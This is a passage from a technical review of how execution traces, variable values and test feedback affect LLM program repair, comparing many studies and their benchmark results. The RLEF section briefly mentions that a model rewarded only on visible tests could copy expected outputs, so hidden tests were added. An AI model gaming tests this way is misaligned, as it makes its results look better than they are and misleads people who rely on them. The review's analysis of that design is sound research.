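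Condensed traces worked better, outperforming the error prompt in four of the six settings, by as much as 7.9 points for GPT-4 on HumanEval-Java. But condensing requires a second call to a strong model, and no condition included that extra call without a trace. The gains could therefore come from the better layout or from the extra model call.

Models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to when to shorten the trace. When Haque and colleagues asked the model whether it was confident that it could make the repair, it always answered yes. They then asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5 and switched to the condensed trace when the score was below 3. In all six settings, this produced fewer correct repairs than always using the condensed trace.

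### Variable values for bugs in real projects

The programs in those datasets are short. Parasaram, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Fact Selection Problem in LLM-Based Program Repair*, used 314 bugs from open-source Python projects such as the data library pandas. They collected seven kinds of information about each bug and built more than 19,000 prompts from every available combination. One kind, "runtime information", gave the values and types of a function's parameters and local variables during the failing test, so it was less detailed than a line-by-line trace.

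The table shows the relative increase in success rate from five of the seven kinds of information, measured on 157 of the bugs. Each increase is averaged over all combinations of the other kinds.

| Information added | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message and stack trace | 48% | 41% |
| GitHub issue | 44% | 20% |
| Values the variables should have had | 8% | 36% |
| Code of the failing test | 6% | 17% |
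| Values the variables did have | 3% | 8% |

Error messages helped far more than variable values. The last row doesn't show the exact benefit of adding variable values to an error message, because some of the prompts in these averages had no error message, but a large benefit is unlikely.

Parasaram and colleagues took the values in the third row from the corrected programs, so a normal repair loop could not provide them. Giving Llama 3 the values the variables should have had helped it more than four times as much as giving it the values they actually had, which suggests that it was missing the correct values. A recorded trace provides only the actual values, and the model has to infer the correct ones from the task description.

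Llama 3 fixed eight bugs only when the prompt included the recorded values, and GPT-3.5 fixed two such bugs. But adding more information could also reduce the number of fixes. One smaller combination had done best on the first half of the bugs, and on the other 157, GPT-3.5 fixed 77 with that combination and 72 with all seven kinds of information. For one pandas bug, 4 of its 15 patches passed the tests when the prompt contained everything, and 12 passed when the prompt contained only the function, the variable values and the GitHub issue. GPT-3.5 did about as well with the function and the issue alone, so the improvement didn't come from the variable values.

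### Four levels of detail on contest problems

*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) compared four levels of feedback in repair loops in which the model wrote up to three programs. This design can show how feedback affects a whole loop, which a single repair attempt can't. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the 165 programming-contest problems in the CodeContests test set. The feedback came from visible tests, and the final program also had to pass hidden tests.

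The least detailed level of feedback was a verdict. The next level gave the expected and actual values for failed tests, with a traceback if the program crashed. The third level added the inputs and outputs of the tests that passed. The most detailed level used LDB's format.

Zheng and colleagues used pass n@k to compare loops with resampling fairly. The model generates k programs in total and submits at most n of them, chosen by their results on the visible tests. A problem counts as solved if any submission is correct. A loop that uses three programs is therefore compared with three independent samples. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

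| Feedback | 70B, 1 from 3 | 70B, 100 from 300 | 8B, 1 from 3 | 8B, 100 from 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 27.3 | 53.5 | 11.9 | 28.0 |
| Verdict | 28.8 | 55.9 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| Failed tests | 29.5 | 56.2 | 10.9 | 29.5 |
| Failed and passed tests | 29.5 | 55.0 | 10.7 | 30.4 |
| LDB | 26.5 | 54.8 | 9.9 | 29.1 |

LDB's block-by-block values gave the lowest score of the four kinds of feedback in every column. With one submission from three programs, both models did worse with LDB than with no feedback. The differences are small (for the 70B model, the three-point gap between LDB and the failed tests is about five problems), but there is no sign that LDB's extra detail helps. Adding failure details to the verdict raised scores by at most 0.7 points, and it lowered the 8B model's score at the larger budget.

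Zheng and colleagues also measured how much the model changed its program between attempts. They gave the variables standard names, so that renaming wouldn't count as a change, and compared the text of successive versions. The more detailed the feedback, the more similar the versions were. They interpret this to mean that detailed feedback encourages a model to patch its existing program, which works if the program has a small bug but wastes attempts if the whole approach is wrong.

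The wording of the request had a similar effect on the larger model. The standard prompt ended with "Give it another try". When Zheng and colleagues told the 70B model to fix the failing test instead, its score with one submission from three rose from 24.1% to 25.2%, while its score with 100 from 300 fell from 56.2% to 55.7%. (The 24.1% is lower than the figure in the table because they sampled more randomly in this experiment.) The 8B model scored lower on both measures with the new wording.

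Prompting the model to think about the problem helped more than any change in feedback. With three programs per problem, GPT-4o solved 27.6% by resampling and 23.1% in a repair loop that returned failed tests. Adding instructions to reason about the solution after a failure raised the loop's score to 31.5%. Llama 3.1 405B solved 32.9%, 35.4% and 40.1% under the same three conditions. The reasoning used extra tokens, so the budgets were equal only in the number of programs. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models failed mostly because they didn't know how to solve the problem, and more detail about a wrong solution did not help with that.

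### Tasks that five repairs had not solved

Adnan and Kuhn tested traces on tasks where four Qwen2.5 models still had assertion failures after an ordinary repair loop with processed error messages. On each task, they ran a second loop of the same length, which started with a new program and returned an annotated trace whenever a visible test ended in an assertion failure. One version traced only the first failing test, and another traced every failing visible test. The table compares the number of tasks each version solved with the number solved by drawing six fresh samples per task.

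| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Resampling | One trace | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, 7B | 320 | 84 | 93 | 76 |
| BigCodeBench, 14B | 258 | 64 | 85 | 68 |
| BigCodeBench, 32B | 222 | 45 | 63 | 66 |
| BigCodeBench, 72B | 214 | 34 | 58 | 51 |
| BigCodeBench, all models | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval, all models | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench, all models | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

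On BigCodeBench, the loop with one trace solved 29.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.4% for resampling. (The abstract gives 26.7% for the trace, but 299 of 1,014 is 29.5%, and only the higher figure fits the reported rise in overall accuracy from 71.9% to 78.4%.) The gap of 72 tasks is about 3.7 standard errors if the tasks are treated as independent, but they are not fully independent because several models can fail the same task, and Adnan and Kuhn ran each setting only once. However, the trace was ahead for all four models, and its lead grew from 9 tasks with the 7B model to 24 with the 72B. Over the whole benchmark, including the tasks the first loop had solved, the difference is smaller, 78.4% against 76.8%.

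HumanEval had too few tasks left to distinguish between the methods. On LiveCodeBench, resampling solved seven more tasks than repair with one trace, and the 7B model accounted for five of those seven.

About 96 of the 299 solutions did not depend on traces, because the second loop wrote them before receiving any feedback. These were its first programs, which were correct on 9.5% of the BigCodeBench tasks. The five repairs produced the remaining 203 or so. Resampling gained only about 132 from its last five programs, so the repairs were more productive than the overall totals suggest.

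But those repairs did not rely only on traces either, because the model still received an ordinary error message when a program crashed, as in the first loop. More importantly, Adnan and Kuhn did not rerun the ordinary loop from a new first program. It scored zero on these tasks only because they selected the tasks it had failed, and a second run would have solved some of them. In their earlier restart experiment on HumanEval, clearing the conversation rescued many ordinary loops. The BigCodeBench result is therefore good evidence that a loop with traces can beat resampling, but it doesn't show how much better the traces were than the error messages alone. All the BigCodeBench tests were also visible, so some of the repaired programs may fit only the tested inputs.

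### Fewer identical resubmissions

With one trace, identical resubmissions fell from 28% to 8% of repair attempts on BigCodeBench and from 23% to 6% on HumanEval. The share of attempts that increased the number of tests passed rose from 13% to 17% on BigCodeBench and from 12% to 24% on HumanEval. The share that reduced it stayed at 7% on BigCodeBench and rose from 11% to 14% on HumanEval. Between a quarter and a third of the replies mentioned the trace, which suggests that the models were at least reading it.

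Selection bias probably exaggerates these changes. The 28% comes only from loops that never succeeded, and a loop that keeps returning the same program will always be in that group. Some of the second loops succeeded, so they would probably have contained fewer resubmissions even without a trace. The drop is large enough that the trace may well have contributed, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

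Adnan and Kuhn found that traces lowered the average similarity between successive programs from 0.96 to 0.91 (1 means identical) on BigCodeBench. This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found that more detailed feedback made successive programs more alike, but both results can be right. The Qwen2.5 loops had hardly been changing their programs, so almost any effect would have been towards larger edits, and a similarity of 0.91 still means a fairly small edit. A trace may get a stuck model to edit its program again without getting it to try another approach. The formats also differ, since LDB asks the model to pick one block to fix.

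### LiveCodeBench with only the visible tests

Hidden tests may be one reason traces failed on LiveCodeBench. On 27.8% of the unsolved tasks, the first loop had produced a program that passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones, so there was no failing input to trace.

Adnan and Kuhn rescored the results using only the visible tests. The loop with one trace passed them on 28.5% of the tasks and the loop with all traces on 26.5%, both close to the original 27.8%. About half of the successes with one trace came from the first program, which the model wrote without seeing a trace. The 7B model's pass rate rose from 12.4% to 18.2%, while the 72B model's fell from 38.4% to 29.3%.

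Selection again worked against the first loop, because the set excludes every task on which it passed both the visible and the hidden tests, so the lack of any clear gain is more striking. Part of the reason may be that the loop kept revising programs that had passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and broke some of them. Adnan and Kuhn did not report how resampling did on the visible tests alone.

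### One trace or several, and the cost in tokens

The models together solved more tasks with one trace than with all traces on every benchmark, although the 32B model did slightly better with all of them on BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The gap of 38 tasks on BigCodeBench is about 1.9 standard errors by the same rough calculation as before, so it could be chance. On BigCodeBench, 19% of replies mentioned the traces when models were given all of them, compared with 25% when they were given one. This fits the idea that extra data can make the useful part harder to find. In preliminary experiments, Haque and colleagues also found that showing all the failing tests did slightly worse than showing one, even without traces.

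Several traces also cost more. Suppose the ordinary loop makes N calls of t tokens each, and adding a trace makes each call ρ times as long. If the loop then needs only N′ calls, it saves tokens when:

ρ · t · N′ < t · N

Dividing both sides by ρ · t · N gives N′/N < 1/ρ, so the trace lowers total token use only if it reduces the number of calls by more than 1 − 1/ρ. On BigCodeBench, one trace raised the average call from 1,795 to 2,061 tokens, so ρ was 1.15 and the number of calls had to fall by more than 13%. It fell by 16%, from 6,086 to 5,095, and total token use fell by 3.9%. The table shows the same calculation for each benchmark.

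| Benchmark and feedback | ρ | Reduction in calls needed | Actual reduction | Change in total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, one trace | 1.15 | 13% | 16% | −3.9% |
| BigCodeBench, all traces | 1.50 | 33% | 15% | +28.2% |
| HumanEval, one trace | 1.21 | 17% | 30% | −16.0% |
| HumanEval, all traces | 1.70 | 41% | 30% | +19.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, one trace | 1.21 | 17% | 3% | +16.7% |
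| LiveCodeBench, all traces | 1.53 | 34% | 2% | +48.9% |

The rule is sound, but the savings in calls are doubtful. The ordinary loop used about six calls on every task because Adnan and Kuhn kept only the tasks on which it had failed every time. A second run without traces would also have solved some tasks early and saved calls. Compared with such a run, one trace might not have saved enough calls on BigCodeBench to justify its use.

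### Implementation slips and wrong algorithms

Adnan and Kuhn attribute the difference between BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench to the kind of mistake involved. A trace should help with an implementation slip, such as the wrong condition in `sum_even`, because the values go wrong at a particular line. It should not help when the model has chosen the wrong algorithm, because every line then correctly carries out that algorithm.

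Suppose a program must return the fewest coins needed to make 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4. If it always takes the largest coin that fits, it takes 4, 1 and 1 and returns 3, but the correct answer is 2, from two coins worth 3. A trace would show the remaining amount going from 6 to 2, 1 and 0, with each step correctly taking the largest coin that fits. The failure detail already shows that the answer is one coin too many, and the model has to infer that the plan itself is wrong.

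The explanation is plausible, but Adnan and Kuhn did not label the causes of the failures, so they don't know how many in either benchmark were slips. The benchmarks also differ in other ways. BigCodeBench tasks call many library functions, and a trace can show what they returned. Contest programs tend to rely on loops, and the trace format drops the middle values of long loops, so a trace could fail to show even a simple slip. The LiveCodeBench tasks were also harder for these models, which solved 31% with the ordinary repair loop, compared with 72% on BigCodeBench. HumanEval could have helped separate these possibilities, because its problems need few libraries and are not contest problems, but its 40 unsolved tasks are too few.

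Some outside evidence supports the claim that models often fail contest problems because their algorithm is wrong. For *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), competitive programmers examined 125 failed submissions from o3-mini and 125 from human contestants of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than the humans in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in the implementation's logic. However, o3-mini is a reasoning model, unlike Qwen2.5, and the benchmark leaves out the easier LeetCode problems. The model also submitted its programs without running them, and it had 45 more submissions than the humans that failed on the sample inputs in the problem description. A repair loop would have caught those failures, so the mix of errors left after five repairs could be different.

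The results on RunBugRun also fit the explanation. Its programs are contest submissions, yet GPT-4 repaired more of them with a trace than without one. People wrote those programs, and people made more of the implementation errors in the comparison with o3-mini. Whether a trace helps may therefore depend on the type of fault rather than the type of problem. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-4 made only 16 extra repairs and GPT-3.5 did worse with traces on the same programs. A direct test would label the failures within a single benchmark as implementation errors or wrong algorithms, then run the same repair loop on both groups with and without traces.

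## Training models to use traces and test feedback

Most of the models in those comparisons had no special training with traces, so they may have missed information that was in the prompt. *CWM* points out that models usually learn code as text, predicting it line by line without seeing what it does when it runs. Ni and colleagues saw signs of this problem in PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. When prompted to explain a bug before repairing it, the model sometimes described exceptions that were not in the trace, and only about 30% of its explanations were correct. Traces still raised the average repair rate of six prompted models by 4 to 5 points. Training could widen the set of prediction rules available to a model, so that the same trace gives it more usable information.

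### Learning from explanations that led to a fix

NExT (short for Naturalized Execution Tuning), the method that Ni and colleagues developed, trains a model on its own successful explanations. Each repair task consists of a description, a faulty program, its tests, and the traces written into the program as comments. The training works as follows:

1. Sample 32 repairs per task from the untrained model, and keep only the hard tasks, where at most 10% of them pass.
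2. Have the model write 32 answers to each hard task, each with an explanation of the bug followed by a corrected program.
3. Run the programs on the task's tests and discard every answer whose program fails.
4. Fine-tune the original model to produce the remaining explanations and programs when given the same prompts.
5. Use the new model to write the next set of answers, and return to step 3.

Ni and colleagues ran ten rounds of training and kept the best version of the model. Each round fine-tuned the original model again, so weak answers from early rounds didn't build up. Nobody had to write explanations by hand, because the tests selected which ones to keep. But the tests checked only the program, so a wrong explanation was kept if the program after it was correct.

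The training tasks came from MBPP-R, a set of incorrect programs that language models had written for MBPP problems. It has 10,047 tasks for training and 1,468, based on different problems, for evaluation. PaLM 2-L's pass@1 on the evaluation tasks rose from 23.2% to 49.3%, compared with 42.9% for GPT-3.5 and 63.2% for GPT-4 without this training. The 49.3% may be slightly high because Ni and colleagues also used the evaluation tasks to choose the best version. Human raters judged 48 of the trained model's explanations for 104 tasks completely correct about the bug, up from 27 before training, but 32 were still wrong.

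### How much of the gain came from traces

Ni and colleagues also ran the whole procedure without traces. The table shows pass@1 on MBPP-R.

| PaLM 2-L | Tested with traces | Tested without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2 | 19.0 |
| Trained with traces | 49.3 | 40.8 |
| Trained without traces | – | 44.1 |

Training without traces improved results by 25.1 points, nearly as much as the 26.1 points gained with them. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at explaining and repairing programs. Traces added 4.2 points before training (23.2% against 19.0%) and 5.2 points after it (49.3% against 44.1%), so training hardly changed how much they helped. This small change is only weak evidence that the model had merely lacked practice in reading traces.

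When Ni and colleagues tested the trace-trained model without traces, it scored 40.8%, still far better than the untrained model. This is useful when running the program takes too much time or compute, but a model that will never receive traces would perform better if it were trained without them.

Traces helped more when the model wrote only the corrected program, without an explanation. Ni and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEvalFix-Plus, a set of 164 faulty HumanEval programs that they had not been trained on. The model that wrote explanations scored 42.5% with traces in both training and testing, and 38.1% without them. The version that wrote only the corrected program scored 44.5% with traces and 31.4% without. Traces may add less when a model writes an explanation because writing it lets the model work out some of what the trace would have shown.

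### TraceFixer and the values a program should have had

*TraceFixer* (Bouzenia, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger benefit from run-time information, but its model also received the values that the variables should have had at the point where the run first went wrong. In practice, a developer would enter these values in a debugger. The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5-small, a small model for code, to rewrite a single faulty line. The rest of its input was that line, the rest of the program, and up to three recorded states leading to the point where the run went wrong.

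Few real bugs come with runnable tests, so Bouzenia and colleagues inserted bugs into working programs. They did this with a separate model, trained on about 47,000 real one-line fixes in reverse so that it learned to turn correct lines into faulty ones. This produced about 103,000 usable examples from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems, and 8,500 from another collection, TheAlgorithms. The table shows the percentage of bugs for which the correct line was the repair model's first suggestion or among its first ten. The comparison model was given only the code.

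| Bugs | First suggestion, code only | First suggestion, TraceFixer | First ten, code only | First ten, TraceFixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted, CodeNet | 50 | 63 | 78 | 87 |
| Inserted, TheAlgorithms | 49 | 57 | 69 | 82 |
| Real | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The models were tested on only 20 real bugs. Each model fixed two with its first suggestion. Within ten suggestions, TraceFixer fixed ten and the code-only model fixed six. Real projects call code from other modules, which the training programs rarely did, and some fixes needed names that appeared in neither the code nor the trace. A fix also counted only if it matched the developer's line exactly.

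The correct values can reveal much of the fix. In one of the real bugs, a line used `range(5)` to build a list of five port numbers, from 88 to 92. The correct list ended at 91, so the model only had to change `range(5)` to `range(4)`. The experiment can't separate the effect of the trace from that of the correct values, because the code-only model had neither. Parasaram and colleagues found correct values more useful than recorded ones when they prompted Llama 3, and that may be true here as well.

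Haque and colleagues tried a similar approach, fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B with and without traces. The resulting models repaired fewer programs than prompted GPT models did. We can learn little about traces from this comparison, because the fine-tuned model was small and had far fewer training examples than TraceFixer.

### Five trace formats on the same repair tasks

In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of models trained with and without traces. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 27,800 repair examples. They made the examples by pairing incorrect APPS submissions with similar correct ones and keeping the tests that only the correct program passed. They then trained the models on other tasks, such as writing code from a description.

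Each version of the repair data either had no traces or used one of these formats:

- NExT writes changed values as comments in the code.
- CodeExecutor lists all the variables after each line, in a log separate from the code.
- Concise is the same log with only the variables that changed.
- SemCoder describes the run line by line in ordinary language, and in a second version GPT-4o writes the description.

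The table shows the percentage of programs repaired. The MBPP programs are a separate set of 378 that Wang and colleagues collected, although they also call their set MBPP-R.

| Training data | MBPP, DeepSeek | MBPP, Llama | MBPP, Gemma | HumanEval, DeepSeek | HumanEval, Llama | HumanEval, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 26.2 | 28.0 | 37.2 |
| Code writing only | 25.4 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 59.1 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
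| Repair, no trace | 39.2 | 29.1 | 24.9 | 43.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Repair, NExT | 37.6 | 29.1 | 26.2 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| Repair, CodeExecutor | 38.4 | 24.9 | 22.8 | 38.4 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
| Repair, Concise | 39.2 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 45.7 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| Repair, SemCoder | 40.5 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 45.7 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Repair, SemCoder by GPT-4o | 37.0 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 53.7 | 38.4 | 35.4 |

On the MBPP programs, only the first SemCoder format beat training without traces for all three models, and its lead was at most five programs. Training with GPT-4o's descriptions did worse than training without traces on MBPP but raised the HumanEval scores by 4.9 to 10.4 points. But every model repaired more HumanEval programs when trained without repair examples. The repair data seems to have harmed the models on these programs, and GPT-4o's descriptions offset part of the loss.

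Wang and colleagues conclude that traces have limited use in fine-tuning. Their results are a little more favourable with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small number of added weights. They tested three models with two LoRA settings each. On the MBPP programs, training with traces in the CodeExecutor format scored 0.8 to 3.5 points higher than training without traces in all six comparisons, although it had scored lower for every model with full fine-tuning. On the HumanEval programs, it scored higher in only three of the six.

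They also gave traces to seven models without fine-tuning them, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, on easy LiveCodeBench problems. The models used the traces either in a repair loop or to choose the best of 16 programs. In 56 comparisons with plain execution results, traces raised the score 21 times, lowered it 21 times and left it unchanged 14 times. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that there were only 26 problems, so one problem could change a score by almost four points. When Wang and colleagues tested repair on the MBPP programs, traces helped in 98 of 112 comparisons. However, the models had several rounds with traces and only one attempt without them, so much of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

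### Why the results differ from NExT's

NExT reports a 26.1-point gain for a trained model over an untrained one, while Wang and colleagues compare two trained models. The comparable result in NExT is a 5.2-point lead over training without traces, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

Several differences could explain the rest. PaLM 2-L learned to write explanations that had led to working fixes. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the prompt included the trace and the model learned to output only the corrected program. This difference can't account for everything, because on HumanEvalFix-Plus, traces helped PaLM 2-L most when it wrote no explanation. The training data may matter more. Ni and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of program, language models' incorrect solutions to MBPP problems. Wang and colleagues trained on contest submissions, which are longer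 and more algorithmic than most of the programs they tested. Their models also had only about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

### Rewarding the result of a whole repair loop

NExT and TraceFixer train a model to make one repair. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on whole repair loops, in which the model writes up to three programs. Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses more likely when they earn more reward than expected. The feedback contained no variable traces.

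The model's feedback and its reward came from different sets of tests. After a program failed a visible test, the prompt for the next one included the failure detail, with a message if the program had run out of time or memory. When the loop ended, Gehring and colleagues ran the last program on the hidden tests too, and assigned the reward r:

- +1 if the final program passed every test, visible and hidden
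- −1 if the final program failed any of them
- −0.2 for a response that contained no valid code

The hidden tests are there because a model rewarded only for the visible ones could copy their expected outputs from the feedback. To keep the model close to its original behaviour, the full reward for a response a, given the conversation c so far, subtracts a penalty:

R = r − β log(π(a | c) / ρ(a | c))

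Here π is the response's probability under the model being trained, ρ is its probability under the original model, and β is 0.05. The final result also counts in full towards the earlier responses, so a failed first program can still earn credit if the loop ends in success.

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests test problems solved with three programs.

| Model | Resampling | Repair loop |
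|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Before training, the loop did about as well as resampling. After training, it scored 6.3 points higher than resampling with the 8B model and 9.8 points higher with the 70B. It also beat resampling by 1.8 to 6.1 points on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which were not part of the training. Training helped less when the budget was larger. When the 70B model could write 100 programs and submit ten, training raised its score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model's programs less varied.

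Some of the 70B model's gain came from practice with contest problems. When Gehring and colleagues trained it on single attempts and then tested it in the loop, it reached 32.9%. Training it in the loop instead raised the score by another 7.2 points. For the 8B model, single-attempt training made almost no difference, so nearly all its improvement came from training in the loop. Fine-tuning the models to imitate 313,639 successful loops from the 70B model left both test scores slightly below where they had started.

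### Checking that the model uses the feedback

Training could also improve the loop by teaching the model to try something different each time, whatever the feedback contains. To test this, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models test results from an incorrect program for an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped when the model's own program passed the real visible tests.

With this irrelevant feedback, the models repaired far fewer programs than with real feedback, and the gap widened when they were allowed more turns. But the chance that at least one of ten loops would succeed fell only slightly. The real feedback therefore made individual repairs more reliable, while much of the models' ability to eventually find a solution came from trying varied programs. Before training, the models often returned the same program again, as the Qwen2.5 models did in Adnan and Kuhn's loops,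 but after training they made larger changes.

In another control, the 8B model trained without test messages and was always asked for two more programs. It solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with feedback. This gap probably overstates the value of the messages, because the control also removed the rule that stopped the loop early, so the model had to replace even a program that had already passed the visible tests and could break it.

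Neither control shows how much the failing inputs and tracebacks helped beyond a plain pass/fail verdict, or whether the same training would make variable traces more useful.

### Code World Model

Meta trained its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, on many more traces. According to *CWM*, the training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions and of the unit tests in about 70,000 versions of real projects. The model learned to predict each line that would run and the resulting variable values, given the code and a starting point.

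The data also included three million records of language-model agents working in software projects. In 45% of them, the agent had to repair a bug that the Meta team had inserted automatically, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a `return` statement. The team had checked that each bug made a test fail. In the other records, the agent worked on real GitHub issues. The team kept the unsuccessful attempts because they wanted the model to learn how a computer responds to an agent's actions as well as which actions succeed.

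Code World Model solved 65.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by generating several candidate patches for each issue and submitting one chosen by a ranking. The score can't be credited to the traces alone, because the model also trained on agent records of the same kind of task and later had reinforcement learning on software engineering problems.

The evidence that the model uses its predictions to debug is more limited. In one example, it wrote a solution to a contest problem, made up tests, and compared the outputs it had predicted with those from running the code. The Meta team had not trained it directly to do this. They planned a "neural debugger" that could jump ahead to a later line without simulating the steps between, or find an input that would bring the program to a chosen state.

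## Letting the model choose what to inspect at run time

A repair system can let the model choose which values to inspect, as a programmer does with a debugger, or have a separate controller choose what the model sees. A few chosen values take up less of the prompt than a full trace, and they can come from places that a line-by-line recorder misses, such as a condition inside an expression. However, choosing them usually takes extra model calls, and a wrong guess about the fault leads the model to inspect the wrong place. Most of these systems also add agents, repair attempts or a memory of earlier failures, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the run-time values helped.

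*DynaFix* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reruns each failed patch that compiles and gives the model a new record of its variables, branches and function calls, but it collects the same kinds of data every time rather than letting the model choose. In one example, a Java function adds up squared differences until the total overflows, and the test reports a null-pointer exception. After the researchers disguised the code by renaming variables and rearranging it, a model without the trace added a useless null check. The trace showed a total of −1,981,357,295, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

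DynaFix repaired 236 single-function bugs with GPT-4 and 186 with GPT-4o, all from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects. These totals don't show how much the repeated tracing contributed, because the rival systems differ from DynaFix in other ways too.

### One bug from hypothesis to patch

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Seeing*, give an example in which the choice of value matters. The bug is in Commons Compress, a Java library for compressed files, in a method that should skip a given number of bytes in an input stream. Its loop looks roughly like this:

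```
while (numToSkip > 0) {
    long skipped = input.skip(numToSkip);
    if (skipped == 0) {
        break;
    }
    numToSkip -= skipped;
}
```

The test expects 10 and gets 0. A repair could go as follows:

1. Hypothesis: either the subtraction on the last line of the loop is wrong, or the loop stops too early. A model that saw only the code and the failure message blamed the subtraction.
2. Probe: the value returned by `input.skip()` can tell these apart, so the model adds a line that logs it, along with the branch taken.
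3. Observation: the log reads `skipped=0` and then `BREAK`. The loop ended on its first pass, and the subtraction never ran.
4. Patch: a stream may skip nothing even though it still has data, so the corrected method calls `read()` to get past the remaining bytes.

A careful reader might have guessed this from the 0 in the failure message, but the method's code alone doesn't determine what the stream returns.

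### TraceCoder's probes and memory

*TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides these steps among three agents that all use the same model. When a program fails a test, the instrumentation agent adds print statements near the parts it suspects. The analysis agent reads their output, writes a repair plan, and suggests where to add print statements next. The repair agent then edits the version of the program without print statements. Adding print statements made only one of 382 correct programs fail its tests.

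The analysis agent also reads a record of the failed attempts on the same task, which includes each attempt's plan, code, error and number of tests passed. If an attempt passes fewer tests than both the previous attempt and the best one so far, TraceCoder goes back to the best one. It allows up to five repair attempts.

Huang and colleagues removed each part in turn to measure how much it contributed. The table shows the percentage of BigCodeBench tasks solved with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

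| Version of TraceCoder | Solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 89.0 |
| Without the record of failed attempts | 86.8 |
| Without going back to the best program | 84.6 |
| Without either | 84.4 |
| Without traces | 78.5 |
| Without traces or the analysis agent | 75.1 |
| First program only | 53.8 |

The complete system scored 35.3 points higher than the first program. Repair with ordinary test feedback accounts for 21.3 of those points. Adding the analysis agent gained another 3.4, which includes any benefit from the record of failures, since only that agent reads it. Traces added the last 10.5 points, or 120 of the 1,140 tasks. This effect is large, but removing the traces also removed the model call that placed the probes, so the two versions did not use equal computation.

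Extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On ClassEval, a benchmark that asks for whole Python classes, TraceCoder solved 82% of the tasks with Gemini and Self-Debugging solved 61%, yet TraceCoder used about 46,000 tokens per task and Self-Debugging used 53,000. Resampling solved 58% with 15 programs per task, using about as many tokens as TraceCoder. That comparison may be unfair to resampling, because Huang and colleagues report using deterministic model settings, which would make the samples less varied. They also used the same tests to guide the repairs and to grade them.

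The gains depend heavily on the model. With Qwen-Plus, TraceCoder beat Self-Debugging on BigCodeBench by only one point. In *TraceGate*, Schuler, Mate and colleagues compared TraceCoder with a simple loop that showed the model only the failure, using small Qwen3.5 models on 1,828 Python repair tasks with two attempts per task. With the 4B model, TraceCoder solved 642 tasks and the simple loop solved 722; with the 9B, they solved 961 and 929; and with the 35B, 1,172 and 1,174. They suggest that their models were too small for TraceCoder. Allowing fewer attempts may also have hurt TraceCoder, since its later probes build on earlier ones.

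### TraceRepair and its competing patches

The Compress bug comes from the evaluation of TraceRepair, a system by Wu and colleagues. Its probe agent picks the variables to log but doesn't try to fix anything. TraceRepair compiles the program with the new logging lines and prompts the agent for another version if compilation fails. The agent produced working probes for 94% of 673 Defects4J bugs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 79% with GPT-3.5.

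TraceRepair stops logging once the trace file exceeds 10 megabytes and puts only the last 2,000 bytes in the prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that the most important values usually come just before the failure. That makes sense for a crash, but after an assertion failure the first wrong value may be much earlier in the run and be cut off. They did not test other limits.

Three repair agents then read the same log. One looks for missing checks, one works out where the wrong value came from, and one compares the code with its comments and documented behaviour. Each writes several patches, and TraceRepair tests them. If none passes, the agents use the log and test results to criticise one another's best patch, then rewrite their own, for up to three rounds. A judge agent then makes a final attempt. The system uses up to 40 model calls per bug.

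TraceRepair correctly fixed 392 of the 673 bugs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 224 with GPT-3.5. Wu and colleagues told the models which line was faulty, so these results don't test whether the models could find it. A fix counted as correct only if it passed the tests and two of the researchers judged it equivalent to the developer's.

They tested the trace and the debate separately on 255 single-function bugs, using DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows the number of bugs fixed.

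| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Without trace | 102 | 154 |
| With trace | 158 | 177 |

The best estimate of what the trace contributed is the 23 extra fixes in the debate column, because the same agents worked on the bugs with and without the trace. The 56 extra fixes in the other column are harder to interpret because they are measured against the plain model's 102, and the paper doesn't state how many patches that model could try. The trace and the debate seem to help with many of the same bugs, since they added 56 and 52 fixes separately but 75 together. Choosing what to log took only about 5,200 of the 77,000 tokens that TraceRepair used per bug.

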